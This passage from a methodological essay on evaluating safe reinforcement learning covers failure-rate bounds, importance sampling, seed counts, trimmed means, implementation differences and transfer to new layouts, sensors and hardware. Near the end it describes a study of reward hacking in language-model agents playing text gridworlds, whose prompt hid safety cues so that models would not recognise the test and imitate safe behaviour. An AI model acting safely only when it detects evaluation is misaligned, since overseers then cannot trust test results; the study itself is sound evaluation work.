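If several policies take the final test, the bounds also need correcting. The simplest correction is to divide the allowed error equally among the policies. For ten policies and an overall error of 5 per cent, each bound gets 0.5 per cent, and the rule for a clean test changes from 3/n to 5.3/n. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* uses fresh scenarios for the final decision and corrects for the number of candidates.

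Yun, Li and Azizan used a protocol that other benchmark papers could copy in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained eight methods with ten seeds each. They used periodic ten-episode evaluations to select one checkpoint per seed, then ran each selected checkpoint for 1,000 test episodes. They counted an episode as safe only if every recorded state satisfied every constraint, and they also reported the largest violation in any episode.

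Ten episodes provide little evidence about safety. A checkpoint that is unsafe in 5 per cent of episodes will have no unsafe episodes in a sample of ten 60 per cent of the time. This does limited damage here because the ten episodes are used only to choose the checkpoint, which is then evaluated on the 1,000 episodes.

In one of their tasks, a simulated quadrotor has to follow a vertical loop whose top is half a metre above a ceiling at 3 metres. The safety constraint is to stay below the ceiling, so good tracking and safety conflict. Each row pools 10,000 episodes across the ten seeds:

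| Method | Safe episodes | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with a low penalty | 47.3% | 0.62 m |
| SAC with a high penalty | 99.9% | 0.004 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 58.6% | 1.79 m |
| CPO | 70.0% | 2.41 m |
| The new method | 100% | 0 |

The second column shows that CPO's worst violation was larger than SAC-Lagrangian's, even though CPO was safe more often. SAC with a high penalty broke the constraint in roughly one episode in a thousand, and never by more than 4 millimetres. A designer could prevent violations that small by setting the ceiling a few centimetres lower in training. A test of 128 episodes would usually have missed them, since a policy that breaks the constraint in one episode in 1,000 has an 88 per cent chance of completing 128 episodes without a violation.

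An average violation can hide the worst case. Yun and colleagues tested a method that switches to a recovery policy when it predicts danger in a lane-keeping task. The vehicle's furthest distance outside the lane in each episode, counted as zero for safe episodes, averaged 0.4 centimetres. But only 2.2 per cent of episodes were unsafe, so the average among those was about 18 centimetres, and the worst was 67 centimetres.

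The new method stayed safe in all 10,000 test episodes, which is consistent with a proof of its safety that assumes a known model of the quadrotor. SAC with a high penalty also had no unsafe episodes in its lane-keeping test, but it has no such proof, so its average failure rate across the ten policies could still be as high as 0.03 per cent. Both the proof and the test cover the new method's whole controller, including a final layer that corrects unsafe actions. When Yun and colleagues switched that layer off in one trained policy, the quadrotor crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes.

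### Making rare failures more frequent

Plain testing needs more episodes as failures become rarer. Estimating a failure probability p with a relative standard error of ε takes about (1 − p)/(pε²) episodes, according to *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022). For ε = 10 per cent, that is about 2,500 episodes when p is 3.9 per cent and 100 billion when p is one in a billion.

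Importance sampling tests the policy in a more dangerous world and corrects for the difference. If x stands for the random events in an episode, p(x) for their normal probability and q(x) for their probability in the test, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) · Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · fᵢ

where fᵢ is 1 if episode i contains an entry and 0 otherwise.

On the short route past the lava, a tester could raise the slip probability on each risky move from 1 to 25 per cent. The agent would then fall in during 68 per cent of episodes. To correct for this, an episode with a slip on the first risky move gets a weight of 0.01/0.25 = 0.04, and one with a slip on the fourth gets 0.04 · (0.99/0.75)³ = 0.092. With safe episodes counted as zero, the expected average is still 3.9 per cent, but its variance is 40 times smaller, so 250 weighted episodes estimate the danger as precisely as 10,000 ordinary ones.

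The tester must know both sets of probabilities and be able to change the random events. A deterministic policy adds no randomness, so Corso and colleagues vary the disturbances in its surroundings, such as sensor noise or a pedestrian's movements, and need a known distribution for them. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) changes the environment's transition probabilities instead. Every event that can lead to failure in the normal world must remain possible in the test. If the tester removed the chance of slipping beside one lava cell, the test would miss the failures caused by that slip, and weighting the results could not account for them.

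A possible failure may never appear in a test if it is unlikely enough. Corso and colleagues estimated how often a controller lets a balancing pendulum fall, either to the left or to the right. The true rate was about 2 in 100,000. With 50,000 episodes, plain testing had an average error about as large as the rate. Their method, which learns where failures occur, reduced the error to about a tenth of that when it used two separate test distributions. With only one distribution, it usually found only one direction of falling and underestimated the rate by 51 per cent. This estimate was consistent despite being wrong, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points over ten repetitions. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes the same danger in a problem with three failure regions, one of which is easy to overlook.

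Large weights are also a problem, because a few episodes can then dominate the estimate. A common precaution is to draw a fixed share of episodes from the normal distribution, as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) does. If that share is 10 per cent, no weight can exceed 10. This limit is much weaker when the tester mixes the distributions separately at every step, because an episode's weight is then the product of the weights at each step.

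The method has worked on a trained walking robot in simulation. In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) used a learned model to rate patches of terrain by risk and made risky ones more frequent in testing. The original policy's estimated failure rate was 3.6 in 10,000. At that rate, about 120,000 ordinary episodes would have produced about 43 failures, but the altered test produced at least 681. The researchers fixed the policy before this test and chose its last adjustable setting on separate episodes.

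Their tests on a physical robot arm show the limits of a small sample. The 95 per cent interval for the original policy's failure rate ran from 6.2 to 16.7 per cent. The 50 trials were weighted so unevenly that, by a standard formula, they were equivalent to about 12 equally weighted trials. That formula measures only how uneven the weights are, so the failure estimate can be more or less precise than one from 12 equally weighted trials.

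Hazard arenas would be harder than the pendulum because a Safety Gym episode has 1,000 steps rather than 20, and Corso and colleagues found that their method failed when it had to control many random variables at once. A tester could avoid long products of weights by changing only the layouts. They could generate a large pool of layouts, more often draw those with hazards crowded around the goal, and give each episode a single weight. This is hardly worth the effort in a simulator when the entry probability is 3.9 per cent. It could be worthwhile at one in 10,000, where plain testing needs about a million episodes for a relative error of 10 per cent.

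## How many training runs a comparison needs

Even ten thousand test episodes show only how safe one policy is. The same algorithm trained with another random seed may produce a policy that is much safer or much more dangerous. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) therefore separately measures how much one fixed policy's results vary between episodes and how much final results vary between training runs.

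When a paper recommends an algorithm, each training run counts as one observation, however many test episodes follow it, because the recommendation is about policies that other people have yet to train. A company about to put one trained robot into a warehouse has a different need. It has to test that robot's policy, and it doesn't matter whether other seeds would have failed.

### What three safe runs rule out

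Suppose a run counts as safe if its final policy has an average cost of at most 25. The bound for a test without any entries then carries over from episodes to runs:

| Runs, all safe | Share of unsafe runs still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 6% |

An algorithm that fails more often than it succeeds can still produce three safe runs out of three. Ray and colleagues used three seeds per environment for the Safety Gym baselines, and Tomilin and colleagues used ten for most of CRAX.

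More training runs are possible on small problems. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trains every variant of its method with 50 seeds and estimates the probability that a new run will reach the second phase of the task in most of its test episodes. When all 50 runs of a variant do so, the paper's two-sided Wilson interval for that probability is 92.9 to 100 per cent.

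These bounds assume that the test episodes classify every run correctly. With few episodes per run, a dangerous policy can pass as safe, so the true uncertainty is larger.

### An interval for the average cost

Sorting runs into safe and unsafe discards information, since a run with a cost of 24 counts the same as one with a cost of 2. The alternative is to average the costs. Take three runs whose policies have average costs of 17, 23 and 29. Their mean is 23, which is below the limit of 25, and their standard deviation is 6. The usual 95 per cent interval for the algorithm's true mean is

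mean ± t · s/√n

where s is the standard deviation between runs, n is the number of runs and t comes from Student's t distribution. For three runs t is 4.30, so the interval is 23 ± 14.9, or about 8 to 38. The algorithm's typical cost could be a third of the limit or one and a half times the limit.

The multiplier is so large because three numbers say little about the spread as well as little about the mean. With many runs it approaches the familiar 1.96. Some papers use 1.96 regardless, among them *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026), and with few runs this makes a big difference:

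| Runs (mean 23, standard deviation 6) | Interval with Student's t | Interval with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.1 to 37.9 | 16.2 to 29.8 |
| 5 | 15.6 to 30.4 | 17.7 to 28.3 |
| 10 | 18.7 to 27.3 | 19.3 to 26.7 |
| 20 | 20.2 to 25.8 | 20.4 to 25.6 |

With three runs drawn from a normal distribution, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the sample mean contains the true mean only 81 per cent of the time, rather than the intended 95. Twenty runs are still too few to establish that this algorithm meets the limit. If the mean and standard deviation stayed the same, it would take 38.

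Another common method is the bootstrap. A program draws n runs at random from the n it has, allowing repeats, and calculates their mean. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95 per cent of the means form the interval. None of these means can lie outside the observed range, so for the three runs above the interval is 17 to 29, about 40 per cent as wide as the t interval. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow with three runs.

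One weakness of Student's t is that it assumes results roughly follow a bell curve. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment that gives the t formula, warns that scores are often skewed and heavy-tailed. Chan and colleagues note that a common reason is that training results often fall into two groups, one near the agent's starting level and one near the level of a successful agent.

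The formula can fail badly when runs fall into two groups. Suppose nine runs in ten end with a cost of about 20 and the tenth ends with a cost of 200. The algorithm's true mean cost is about 38, well over the limit. But a sample of three runs has a 73 per cent chance of containing no failure, and the interval will then usually be narrow and close to 20, making the algorithm look safe and very consistent.

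### CRAX's twenty seeds

To find out how many seeds their benchmark needs, Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight algorithms with 20 seeds on the easiest level of all eight tasks, for a total of 1,280 runs. They calculated the 95 per cent interval for the final score as they added seeds. Half the interval's width, as a percentage of the mean, was about 90 per cent with two seeds, 40 with three and 22 with five. These figures are averages over tasks, algorithms, and both return and cost.

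The CRAX paper does not name the formula behind its intervals, but they appear to be based on Student's t. With a fixed multiplier of 1.96, going from two to five runs would narrow the interval only from 90 to roughly 60 per cent. Student's t halves the width between three and five runs, close to the observed fall from 40 to 22 per cent, although between two and three runs it predicts a steeper fall than the one observed. Much of the early narrowing therefore comes from the multiplier, which is large for very small samples and shrinks as runs are added.

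Tomilin and colleagues conclude that seeds beyond the fifth add little precision on most tasks. Stopping at five is a reasonable use of computing time, but the further gain is small only in comparison with the 90 per cent interval at the start. If the spread between runs stayed the same, an interval of 22 per cent at five seeds would shrink to about 13 per cent at ten and 8 per cent at twenty. These reductions matter because differences of 10 or 15 per cent between algorithms are common in the results.

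The half-width also varied widely between tasks. With ten seeds, it was around 5 per cent on Goal and Circle but around 30 per cent on Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. On the hardest tasks, it was still about 30 per cent with twenty seeds, because an agent occasionally fails to learn anything useful.

Even a 5 per cent interval is too wide to support some judgements that an algorithm is safe or unsafe. On the easiest Goal level, the earlier comparison counted PPO-Lagrangian as safe at an average cost of 24.9 and FOCOPS as unsafe at 25.1. Five per cent of 25 is 1.25, about six times the 0.2 difference between them. The intervals for these two costs may be narrower than the average over algorithms, but the results give no reason to expect that another ten seeds would reliably put them in the same order.

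On Push and Reach, the intervals were narrower with three seeds than with twenty because the first three runs happened to give similar results, and the results of the next 17 differed from them. A reader who saw only the three-seed intervals could not have known this.

Another experiment in the CRAX paper shows what this can do to a ranking. To test the algorithms' settings, Tomilin and colleagues trained several variants of each with three seeds, and one variant always had the default settings of the main comparison, with the same 500 million training steps. The same algorithm with the same listed settings therefore has a return from three runs and another from ten:

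| Algorithm | Goal, 3 runs | Goal, 10 runs | Push, 3 runs | Push, 10 runs | Reach, 3 runs | Reach, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.5 | 34.3 | 32.1 | 26.6 | 56.8 | 100.2 |
| PPOPID | 34.6 | 34.0 | 20.8 | 17.2 | 67.9 | 89.4 |
| PPOSauté | 34.6 | 33.9 | 16.6 | 41.7 | 24.8 | 176.6 |
| P3O | 34.5 | 33.6 | 47.9 | 47.7 | 31.4 | 98.6 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 37.2 | 52.8 | 64.3 | 120.7 | 149.4 |

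The two experiments agree to within one point on Goal. On Reach, PPOSauté ranks last of these five with three runs and first with ten. Its average cost on Push was 48.4 in one experiment and 244.3 in the other. All five returns on Reach are higher with ten runs, so something besides the number of runs may have contributed. But the large disagreements occur on Reach and Push, the two tasks where three runs had already proved misleading.

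### How many runs to tell two algorithms apart

The number of runs for a comparison depends on the spread between runs and on the difference worth detecting. With the same significance level and chance of detection as in the comparison of two policies, the standard approximation is

n = 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / Δ²

runs per algorithm, where Δ is the true difference in average cost. With s = 6, a difference of 10 takes about 6 runs per algorithm, a difference of 5 takes 23, and a difference of 2 takes 142. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

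*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for pretrained models, arrives at similar numbers in a different setting. At the run-to-run spread it measured, detecting a gain of 5 percentage points takes 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes about 100. It also warns that s in the formula must be the spread between independent runs, not the step-to-step variation in one training curve or the spread between test episodes of one policy.

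Comparing how often two algorithms produce an unsafe policy takes even more runs. If one algorithm produces an unsafe policy in one run out of ten and the other in three out of ten, detecting the difference takes about 59 runs of each.

Comparing two algorithms with three runs each gives only weak evidence, even in the best case, where all three policies from algorithm A are safer than all three from algorithm B. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so if the algorithms were identical, this result would still occur by chance one time in 20, and complete separation in either direction one time in 10. With equal numbers of runs, a two-sided test of this kind needs at least four per algorithm to reach the 5 per cent level.

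Researchers sometimes run both algorithms with the same seeds and compare the results pair by pair. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this with three seeds and reports each result. One of its two methods had the lower cost in all three pairs in two environments, and in two of the three pairs in the others. If the methods were equally good, a given method would still have the lower cost in all three pairs one time in eight.

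Pairing training runs by seed is also weaker than testing two finished policies on the same layouts. A shared seed gives both agents the same starting conditions, but once they act differently, they visit different states and learn from different experience. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning*, the neural-network variants and the simpler ones share 50 seeds, but even the environment's random numbers differ between them. Pairing does no harm, but it may not reduce the number of runs needed.

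Larger tables of results give more chances for false positives. CRAX has 24 combinations of task and level, so comparing every pair of eight algorithms on each one takes 672 comparisons (28 pairs × 24 combinations). Even if no algorithm differed from any other, around 34 of those comparisons would be expected to show a significant difference at the 5 per cent level.

### Ten thousand episodes from ten policies

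Many papers pool their test episodes, but episodes from the same policy aren't independent, because they all depend on what that policy learned. If a researcher trains ten policies and runs each for 1,000 episodes, the result is not 10,000 independent trials.

Statisticians measure this with the within-run correlation ρ. It is 0 if all ten policies are equally dangerous, and 1 if each policy is either safe in every episode or unsafe in every episode. For k runs with m episodes each, the pooled episodes are worth

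k · m / (1 + (m − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With ten runs, 1,000 episodes per run and ρ = 0.05, the divisor is 50.95 and the 10,000 episodes are worth about 196.

Even a correlation of 0.05, which does not require extreme differences between policies, makes the average much less certain. If 5 per cent of all episodes are unsafe, this correlation means that the policies' individual rates have a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, with some policies near zero and a few above 10 per cent. Treating the episodes as independent would give an uncertainty of ±0.4 points around the 5 per cent average, when the correct figure is about ±3 points.

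Running more episodes per policy adds little information. At this correlation, 100 episodes from each of ten policies give as much information as 168 independent episodes, and 1,000 from each give as much as 196. The limit is 200, however many episodes are run. Doubling the number of training runs to twenty, with 100 episodes from each policy, gives the equivalent of 336.

The same holds for average cost. Suppose the costs of single episodes vary as much as the mixed agent's did (a standard deviation of about 49) and the policies' true averages have a standard deviation of 6. Three runs tested on infinitely many episodes would give a standard error of 3.5, while ten runs tested on 128 episodes each would give 2.3.

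In the quadrotor experiment by Yun and colleagues, the correlation was probably close to 1 for CPO, which stayed below the ceiling in 70.0 per cent of its 10,000 pooled episodes. Its average over the middle runs, without the two best and two worst, was 83.3 per cent. Both figures match exactly if seven of the ten policies were safe in all 1,000 episodes and three were safe in none. The middle six runs would then include five at 100 per cent and one at zero, for an average of 83.3 per cent.

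If seven of the ten policies were safe in every episode and the other three in none, "70 per cent safe" describes none of them. Treating the 10,000 episodes as independent would give a 95 per cent interval of 69 to 71 per cent. The relevant count is seven safe policies out of ten, which gives an exact binomial interval of 35 to 93 per cent.

The 10,000 episodes measure the average safety of these ten policies precisely, but they provide much less information about an eleventh. All ten runs of the new method of Yun and colleagues were safe, though that result alone is consistent with up to 26 per cent of further runs being unsafe. The mathematical proof supplies the missing assurance, since it covers the controller whatever the seed.

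### Leaving out the worst runs

Leike and colleagues left out the worst quarter of their gridworld runs, so their graphs average over 15 of the 20 seeds. They explain that this greatly reduces the variance, since A2C, one of the two algorithms, is unstable because its policy sometimes loses its randomness too early and stops exploring.

Trimming failed runs is partly defensible when the metric is return. A researcher whose training run fails can discard the policy and train again, so the return of the successful runs is close to what a user of the algorithm would end up with. The published average is higher than the average over all runs, but a reader who knows about the trimming can allow for it.

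When a benchmark measures safety, the discarded runs may be the most important ones. If 15 of 20 runs end with an average cost of 20 and the other five with an average cost of 200, the mean over all runs is 65. Discarding the worst quarter lowers the mean to 20, and the algorithm passes at a limit of 25. A cautious user would want to know that a quarter of the runs produce a dangerous policy, but can't learn this from the trimmed mean. The user can train again after a failed run only if somebody tests the policy and notices the failure.

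Discarding runs is a bigger problem when measuring harm during training, because starting again does not undo the harm. In the island task, a robot that walks into the water during a discarded run is still broken. The count of more than 100 water entries covers only the runs kept after trimming, so it omits any entries in the discarded runs.

Trimming the worst runs misrepresents the algorithm whether the researcher ranks them by cost or by return. Removing the runs with the highest cost lowers the average cost, but removing those with the lowest return can raise it. In a hazard arena, the runs with the lowest return can include the safest policies, since a robot that stands still has a low return and no cost.

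Leike and colleagues disclosed this procedure, and it hardly affects their argument because they wanted to show that two standard agents behave unsafely, which the agents did even in their better runs. A paper claiming that an algorithm is safe could not use the same procedure.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, a more balanced form of trimming. It pools the runs from all tasks on a common scale, drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores, and averages the rest. One extreme run can't distort it as it can an ordinary mean. Its confidence intervals are also narrower than the median's for the same number of runs, because the median depends on only the middle one or two results. This helps when comparing typical returns, since studies commonly use only three to ten runs per task.

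But the interquartile mean discards the worst quarter of the runs, so raising their cost from 30 to 900 would not change it. Because the method combines tasks, the discarded runs can all come from the same few environments. With 18 environments and three runs in each, as in the Safety Gym baselines, an algorithm could be disastrously unsafe in every run on four environments without affecting the result.

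The interquartile mean, which averages only the middle runs, can make an algorithm look safer or less safe than the pooled share does. It made CPO look safer on the quadrotor, at 83.3 per cent against a pooled share of 70.0. For SAC-Lagrangian in the lane-keeping task of Yun and colleagues, it was 16.7 per cent against 30.0, which fits three safe runs and seven unsafe ones. The interquartile mean moves towards the result of most runs, so it understates the danger when a minority of runs are unsafe.

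The simplest remedy is to also report the worst run, meaning the lowest share of safe episodes that any policy achieved, or the highest average cost. If the inference about CPO is right, its lowest share is 0 per cent, and reporting that would keep readers from thinking the algorithm is safe most of the time. Yun and colleagues partly do this by reporting the pooled share and the largest violation alongside the average over the middle runs.

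However, a minimum depends on the number of runs. An algorithm that fails in one run in ten will show at least one failure in 27 per cent of experiments with three runs, 65 per cent with ten and 88 per cent with twenty. More runs tend to give a worse minimum, so minimums are comparable only between algorithms with equal numbers of runs.

Chan and colleagues propose a more stable measure, the average over the worst few runs, which applies the tail average to runs instead of episodes. When they tested five algorithms on simulated robots and four on 60 Atari games, the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. Agarwal and colleagues suggest drawing a performance profile, a curve that shows the share of runs above each possible score. For safety, the curve could show the share of runs above each possible cost, so readers could see how common costs above 25,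 50 or 100 were.

With ten runs or fewer, a paper can print every result. Such a list would also show when a change has inconsistent effects. For example, one part of the image feedback that Tetteh and Fleming tested lowered the average cost over three seeds but raised the cost for one of them.

### The same algorithm in different code

When somebody else trains an algorithm, the software may change as well as the seed. Two implementations of the same published algorithm can differ in network size, in how they scale observations, or in dozens of details missing from the original paper.

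To check their own library, SafePO, Ji and colleagues compared it with older implementations on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. On PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian had a cost of 1.50 times the limit in SafePO and 0.77 times the limit in the code that OpenAI had released with Safety Gym. In unsafe steps that is about 37.5 and 19.3 per episode. The same algorithm fails in one library and passes in the other. (OmniSafe, the third library, has it at 25.8, which fails by less than one step.)

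The older code also had the higher return, 0.66 of PPO's against 0.47, so its lower cost didn't come from the robot moving less. Ji and colleagues conclude that SafePO does as well as the existing implementations or better, which may be true on average but isn't true in this comparison.

Results also differ between implementations on tasks other than PointGoal1. For PPO-Lagrangian, the verdict differs between the two libraries on three of the ten tasks. On CarButton1, FOCOPS had 1.21 times the permitted cost in SafePO and 6.02 times in its inventors' code, where it also earned far more return (0.53 against 0.04). TRPO-Lagrangian was more consistent on PointGoal1, where it met the limit in all three implementations that Ji and colleagues tested.

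It is hard to say how much of this is due to the code, because each entry is based on about three seeds and the table gives only averages. A gap of 18 between two sets of three runs would be statistically significant if the standard deviation between runs was 6. If it was above about 8, the gap would not be significant, and differences between seeds could account for it. Twenty runs with each library would show whether the code or the seeds explain the gap.

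The distinction matters less to readers of benchmark results than to the libraries' developers. Either way, the claim "PPO-Lagrangian is safe on PointGoal1" holds only for a particular program with particular seeds, not for the algorithm in general. A paper that copies a competing method's score from an earlier publication, instead of running both methods in the same code, adds uncertainty about the implementation to its comparison.

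### Settings that decide the winner

Within one program, the results still depend on settings that have nothing to do with safety. CRAX took its defaults from software whose authors had tuned it for making robots walk without any constraints. One of them is the cap on changes to an action's probability, which had such a large effect on Push. The detailed results that Tomilin and colleagues give for that task's easiest level show how it can change a ranking:

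| Algorithm | Return, cap 0.3 | Return, cap 0.2 | Return, cap 0.1 | Cost, cap 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 74.7 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PPOPID | 31.4 | 75.3 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 66.7 | 82.1 | 25.9 |

FOCOPS doesn't use this cap. In the main comparison, it did best on this level of Push, with a return of 64.3 to PPO-Lagrangian's 26.6. With the lower cap, PPO-Lagrangian beats that 64.3 after 300 million training steps instead of 500 million. It also beats FOCOPS's best safe return in any tested setting, 71.2.

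Each of these numbers comes from only three runs, and results from three runs have been misleading on this task before. But chance is unlikely to explain why three different algorithms improved to almost the same return and why the intermediate cap gave returns in between.

Giving every algorithm the same settings does not make a comparison fair either. A second shared setting determines how strongly training rewards the policy for staying random. At the default value of 0.005, FOCOPS had a return of 50.3 on Push, and the other three algorithms had returns between 25 and 34. At 0.02, FOCOPS had a return of 29.3, and the other three had returns between 70 and 75. Changing this setting moved FOCOPS from the highest return of the four to the lowest, although it does not change how any of them handles the constraint.

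Cost barely changed in these experiments. On Push, the costs of all four algorithms stayed within about a point of 25 at both values. Tuning in CRAX therefore mostly affects which safe agent gets the highest reward, whereas the libraries that Ji and colleagues compared gave conflicting results about which agents were safe. PPOSauté is an exception in CRAX, because its average cost on the easiest Goal level was either about 100 or close to zero, depending on how it discounts its remaining cost budget.

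A fair comparison gives every algorithm the same amount of tuning and reports that amount. When a setting is chosen as the best of many, part of its score comes from lucky seeds, so it needs new training runs before its score is reported. In CRAX, one PPO run of 500 million steps on Reach takes 13 minutes on a single graphics processor, so retraining with ten new seeds takes a little over two hours.

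## What a good score says about other settings

In the lava world that Leike and colleagues built in 2017, an agent must cross a bridge to get past a lake of lava. It trains for a million steps on one layout. The test layouts move the bridge up or down by one cell. A successful crossing earns a return of about 40, but on the shifted layouts Rainbow averaged −72.5 and A2C averaged −78.5.

The agents behaved erratically, sometimes running straight at the lava and sometimes bumping into the same wall for the whole episode. Falling in quickly scores about −55 (−50 for the lava and −1 for each step), while spending 100 steps against a wall scores −100. If every episode ended in one of these two ways, Rainbow got stuck in about two episodes out of five and A2C in about half. Getting stuck is harmless but lowers the average return more than falling into the lava does, so the returns alone show that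 both agents failed but not how often they entered the lava.

Both agents could see the lava in its new position, because their input covers the whole board. But the lava never moved during training, so they could earn full reward by learning one route, without learning to look for the lava.

Leike and colleagues suggest two remedies. The agent could learn to sense the lava and avoid it, or it could take the path that stays furthest from the lava in the training layout. The second remedy also helps against small changes that the agent cannot sense. A path two cells from the lava remains safe if the lava shifts by one cell, but may not if it shifts by two.

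### New layouts

In lava world, Leike and colleagues trained on a single layout because, they argue, training on many variants would make the test layout a familiar kind of problem and require much weaker generalisation. A good score would therefore mean that the agent can handle an arrangement unlike any in its training. Safety Gym trains on many variants, so a robot that scores well has shown only that it can handle another layout from the generator it trained on.

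Ray and colleagues also considered the second kind of problem. They call robustness to such shifts a key issue for safety and note that their environments allow many natural divisions into training and test layouts. For instance, one could train a robot only on layouts where hazards stand apart, then test it on layouts where they form a wall with a gap. If its cost stayed low in the test, the robot would have learned something more general than how to weave between scattered hazards.

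CRAX comes close to such a test. Tomilin and colleagues trained agents on the three difficulty levels in turn, dividing the usual 500 million steps equally among them, and compared this with training on the hardest level alone. Agents that started on easier levels did no better in Goal, but in Reach they got more reward with every algorithm except PPOPID.

In a second experiment, PPO was trained without a constraint for half the steps, and its network was then used as the starting point for a constrained algorithm. In Reach, every algorithm except FOCOPS still finished above the cost limit after 250 million steps of constrained training, so unsafe behavior can evidently persist through a lot of retraining. In Walker Pathway, however, the same procedure improved the results, because agents trained with the constraint from the start were so cautious that they left some of the allowed cost unused.

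Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) also found that training on easier levels can help. Their benchmark, *HASARD*, is a set of tasks built on the engine of the video game Doom. In one task, the agent collects health items and avoids harmful ones. Training on three levels in turn, with the same total number of steps, raised its reward on the hardest level from 6.65 to 18.82, while its cost rose only from 3.89 to 4.90.

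In all these experiments, the agent trains on the hardest level before the test. The results show how useful earlier experience is for further learning, but a designer also needs to know how the agent behaves in a harder arena before it trains there. Researchers could easily measure this in CRAX because the same network already works at every level. They could run the finished Level 1 policies on Level 3 and record the cost.

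### New sensors and new bodies

CRAX's robots normally detect goals and hazards with lidar. Tomilin and colleagues also trained four algorithms (PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS) on 64 × 64 pixel camera images. One camera sits on the robot and the other films it from outside. These agents were trained from scratch on camera images, so the experiment tests whether an algorithm that works with one kind of sensor also works with another.

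On five of the eight tasks, none of the four algorithms learned a meaningful policy from images. PPO, which ignores cost, also failed, so these tasks were hard to learn from images even without a safety constraint. On the easiest levels of the other three tasks, Goal, Push and Circle, every algorithm earned less with the robot's own camera than with lidar, and even less with the outside camera. No algorithm learned to push the box with the outside camera. The constrained algorithms also stayed within the cost limit less reliably, and results varied more between seeds.

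A natural explanation is that lidar readings already distinguish hazards from goals, whereas an agent with a camera has to learn which patches of colour are dangerous and how far away they are.

Two experiments in HASARD support this. In one task, the agent carries weapons back to a base, and carrying too much weight adds to its cost. Replacing each camera image with one in which every type of object had its own fixed colour raised PPOPID's reward by 21 per cent at a similar cost. In another task, the agent must climb down a cave without long falls. Adding the distance of every pixel to the image raised PPO's reward by 34 per cent. PPO ignores cost, though, so the second result shows that judging depth was hard but doesn't measure safety.

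HASARD also differs from the real world, because the Doom engine lacks detailed physics. HASARD's designers expect that behaviour learned in the benchmark would need significant adaptation before real-world use.

A new robot is a bigger change than a new camera. In CRAX, the network for the Point robot takes 62 numbers as input and outputs two, while the network for the humanoid takes 376 and outputs 17. A network trained for one cannot run on the other, so only the algorithm carries over, and it has to train a new network from scratch. PPO-Lagrangian's failure with the four-legged Doggo showed that success with one robot is weak evidence of success with another.

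### From simulator to hardware

The same robot can also behave differently because a real motor is weaker, or a real floor more slippery, than in simulation. Mestres and colleagues prepared for this by varying the physics during training. For the Unitree G1 humanoid, they varied friction, pushes to the body, and errors in the estimated centre of mass and joint positions. For the small Crazyflie drone, they varied thrust, drag and the delay before a command takes effect. They then ran the trained policies on the real robots without further training.

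Training a policy on many simulated drones uses the same idea as redrawing the layout in Safety Gym. If the real drone behaves like one of the simulated ones, the policy has already trained on a similar drone, but there is no such assurance if the real motors respond more slowly than any in the simulation.

The paper's title refers to deployment on humanoid and aerial robots, but its safety figures come from simulation. Mestres and colleagues plot the share of simulated training episodes with a violation, over five seeds. For the real drone, they write that the policy "successfully avoids obstacles while staying within the arena boundary" and show photographs and videos, but they don't report the number of flights or a violation rate. The demonstration shows that a policy that had never flown outside a simulator can work on the hardware, which is an achievement, but it doesn't show how often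 the policy fails.

A first estimate would take about ten minutes in the air. The training target was a violation in at most 5 per cent of episodes, and 59 flights without a violation, each lasting ten seconds as in the simulation, would support that figure at 95 per cent confidence. The obstacles would have to vary across flights, with some heading for the drone, or the test would cover little more than a single situation.

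The theorem that Mestres and colleagues provide applies to the environment in which the policy trained, which is the simulator, so it does not cover the real robot. They also acknowledge that their experiments do not meet some of its conditions, such as the number of episodes per update and the size of each update. Their results are still better evidence about real robots than a score in a hazard arena, but Vignola and colleagues went further by measuring the collision cost of their remote-controlled car on the real machine.

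### Misreading the grid or ignoring the danger

A score alone rarely shows why an agent entered an unsafe region in a new setting. The agent may have misidentified the region, or it may have recognised it as unsafe and entered anyway. Fixing the first fault requires better perception, while fixing the second requires a different objective.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, provide a useful case. They turned the 2017 gridworlds into text and had four language models play them without any training on the task. The board appears as rows of characters, with "A" for the agent and "L" for lava. At each step, the model sees the board and its last four moves, writes down its reasoning and chooses a direction. The prompt does not mention goals, rewards or dangers, partly so that the models would not recognise a well-known safety test and imitate safe behaviour.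 Each model played 100 episodes per world, with at most 50 steps in each. Two of the models came from OpenAI and two from the Chinese Qwen series:

| Model | Island navigation, return | Lava world, return | Successful lava crossings (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.7 | −34.9 | 1 in 5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 46.0 | −34.1 | 1 in 5 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 45.2 | −54.7 | 1 in 50 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 45.5 | −6.5 | 1 in 2 |

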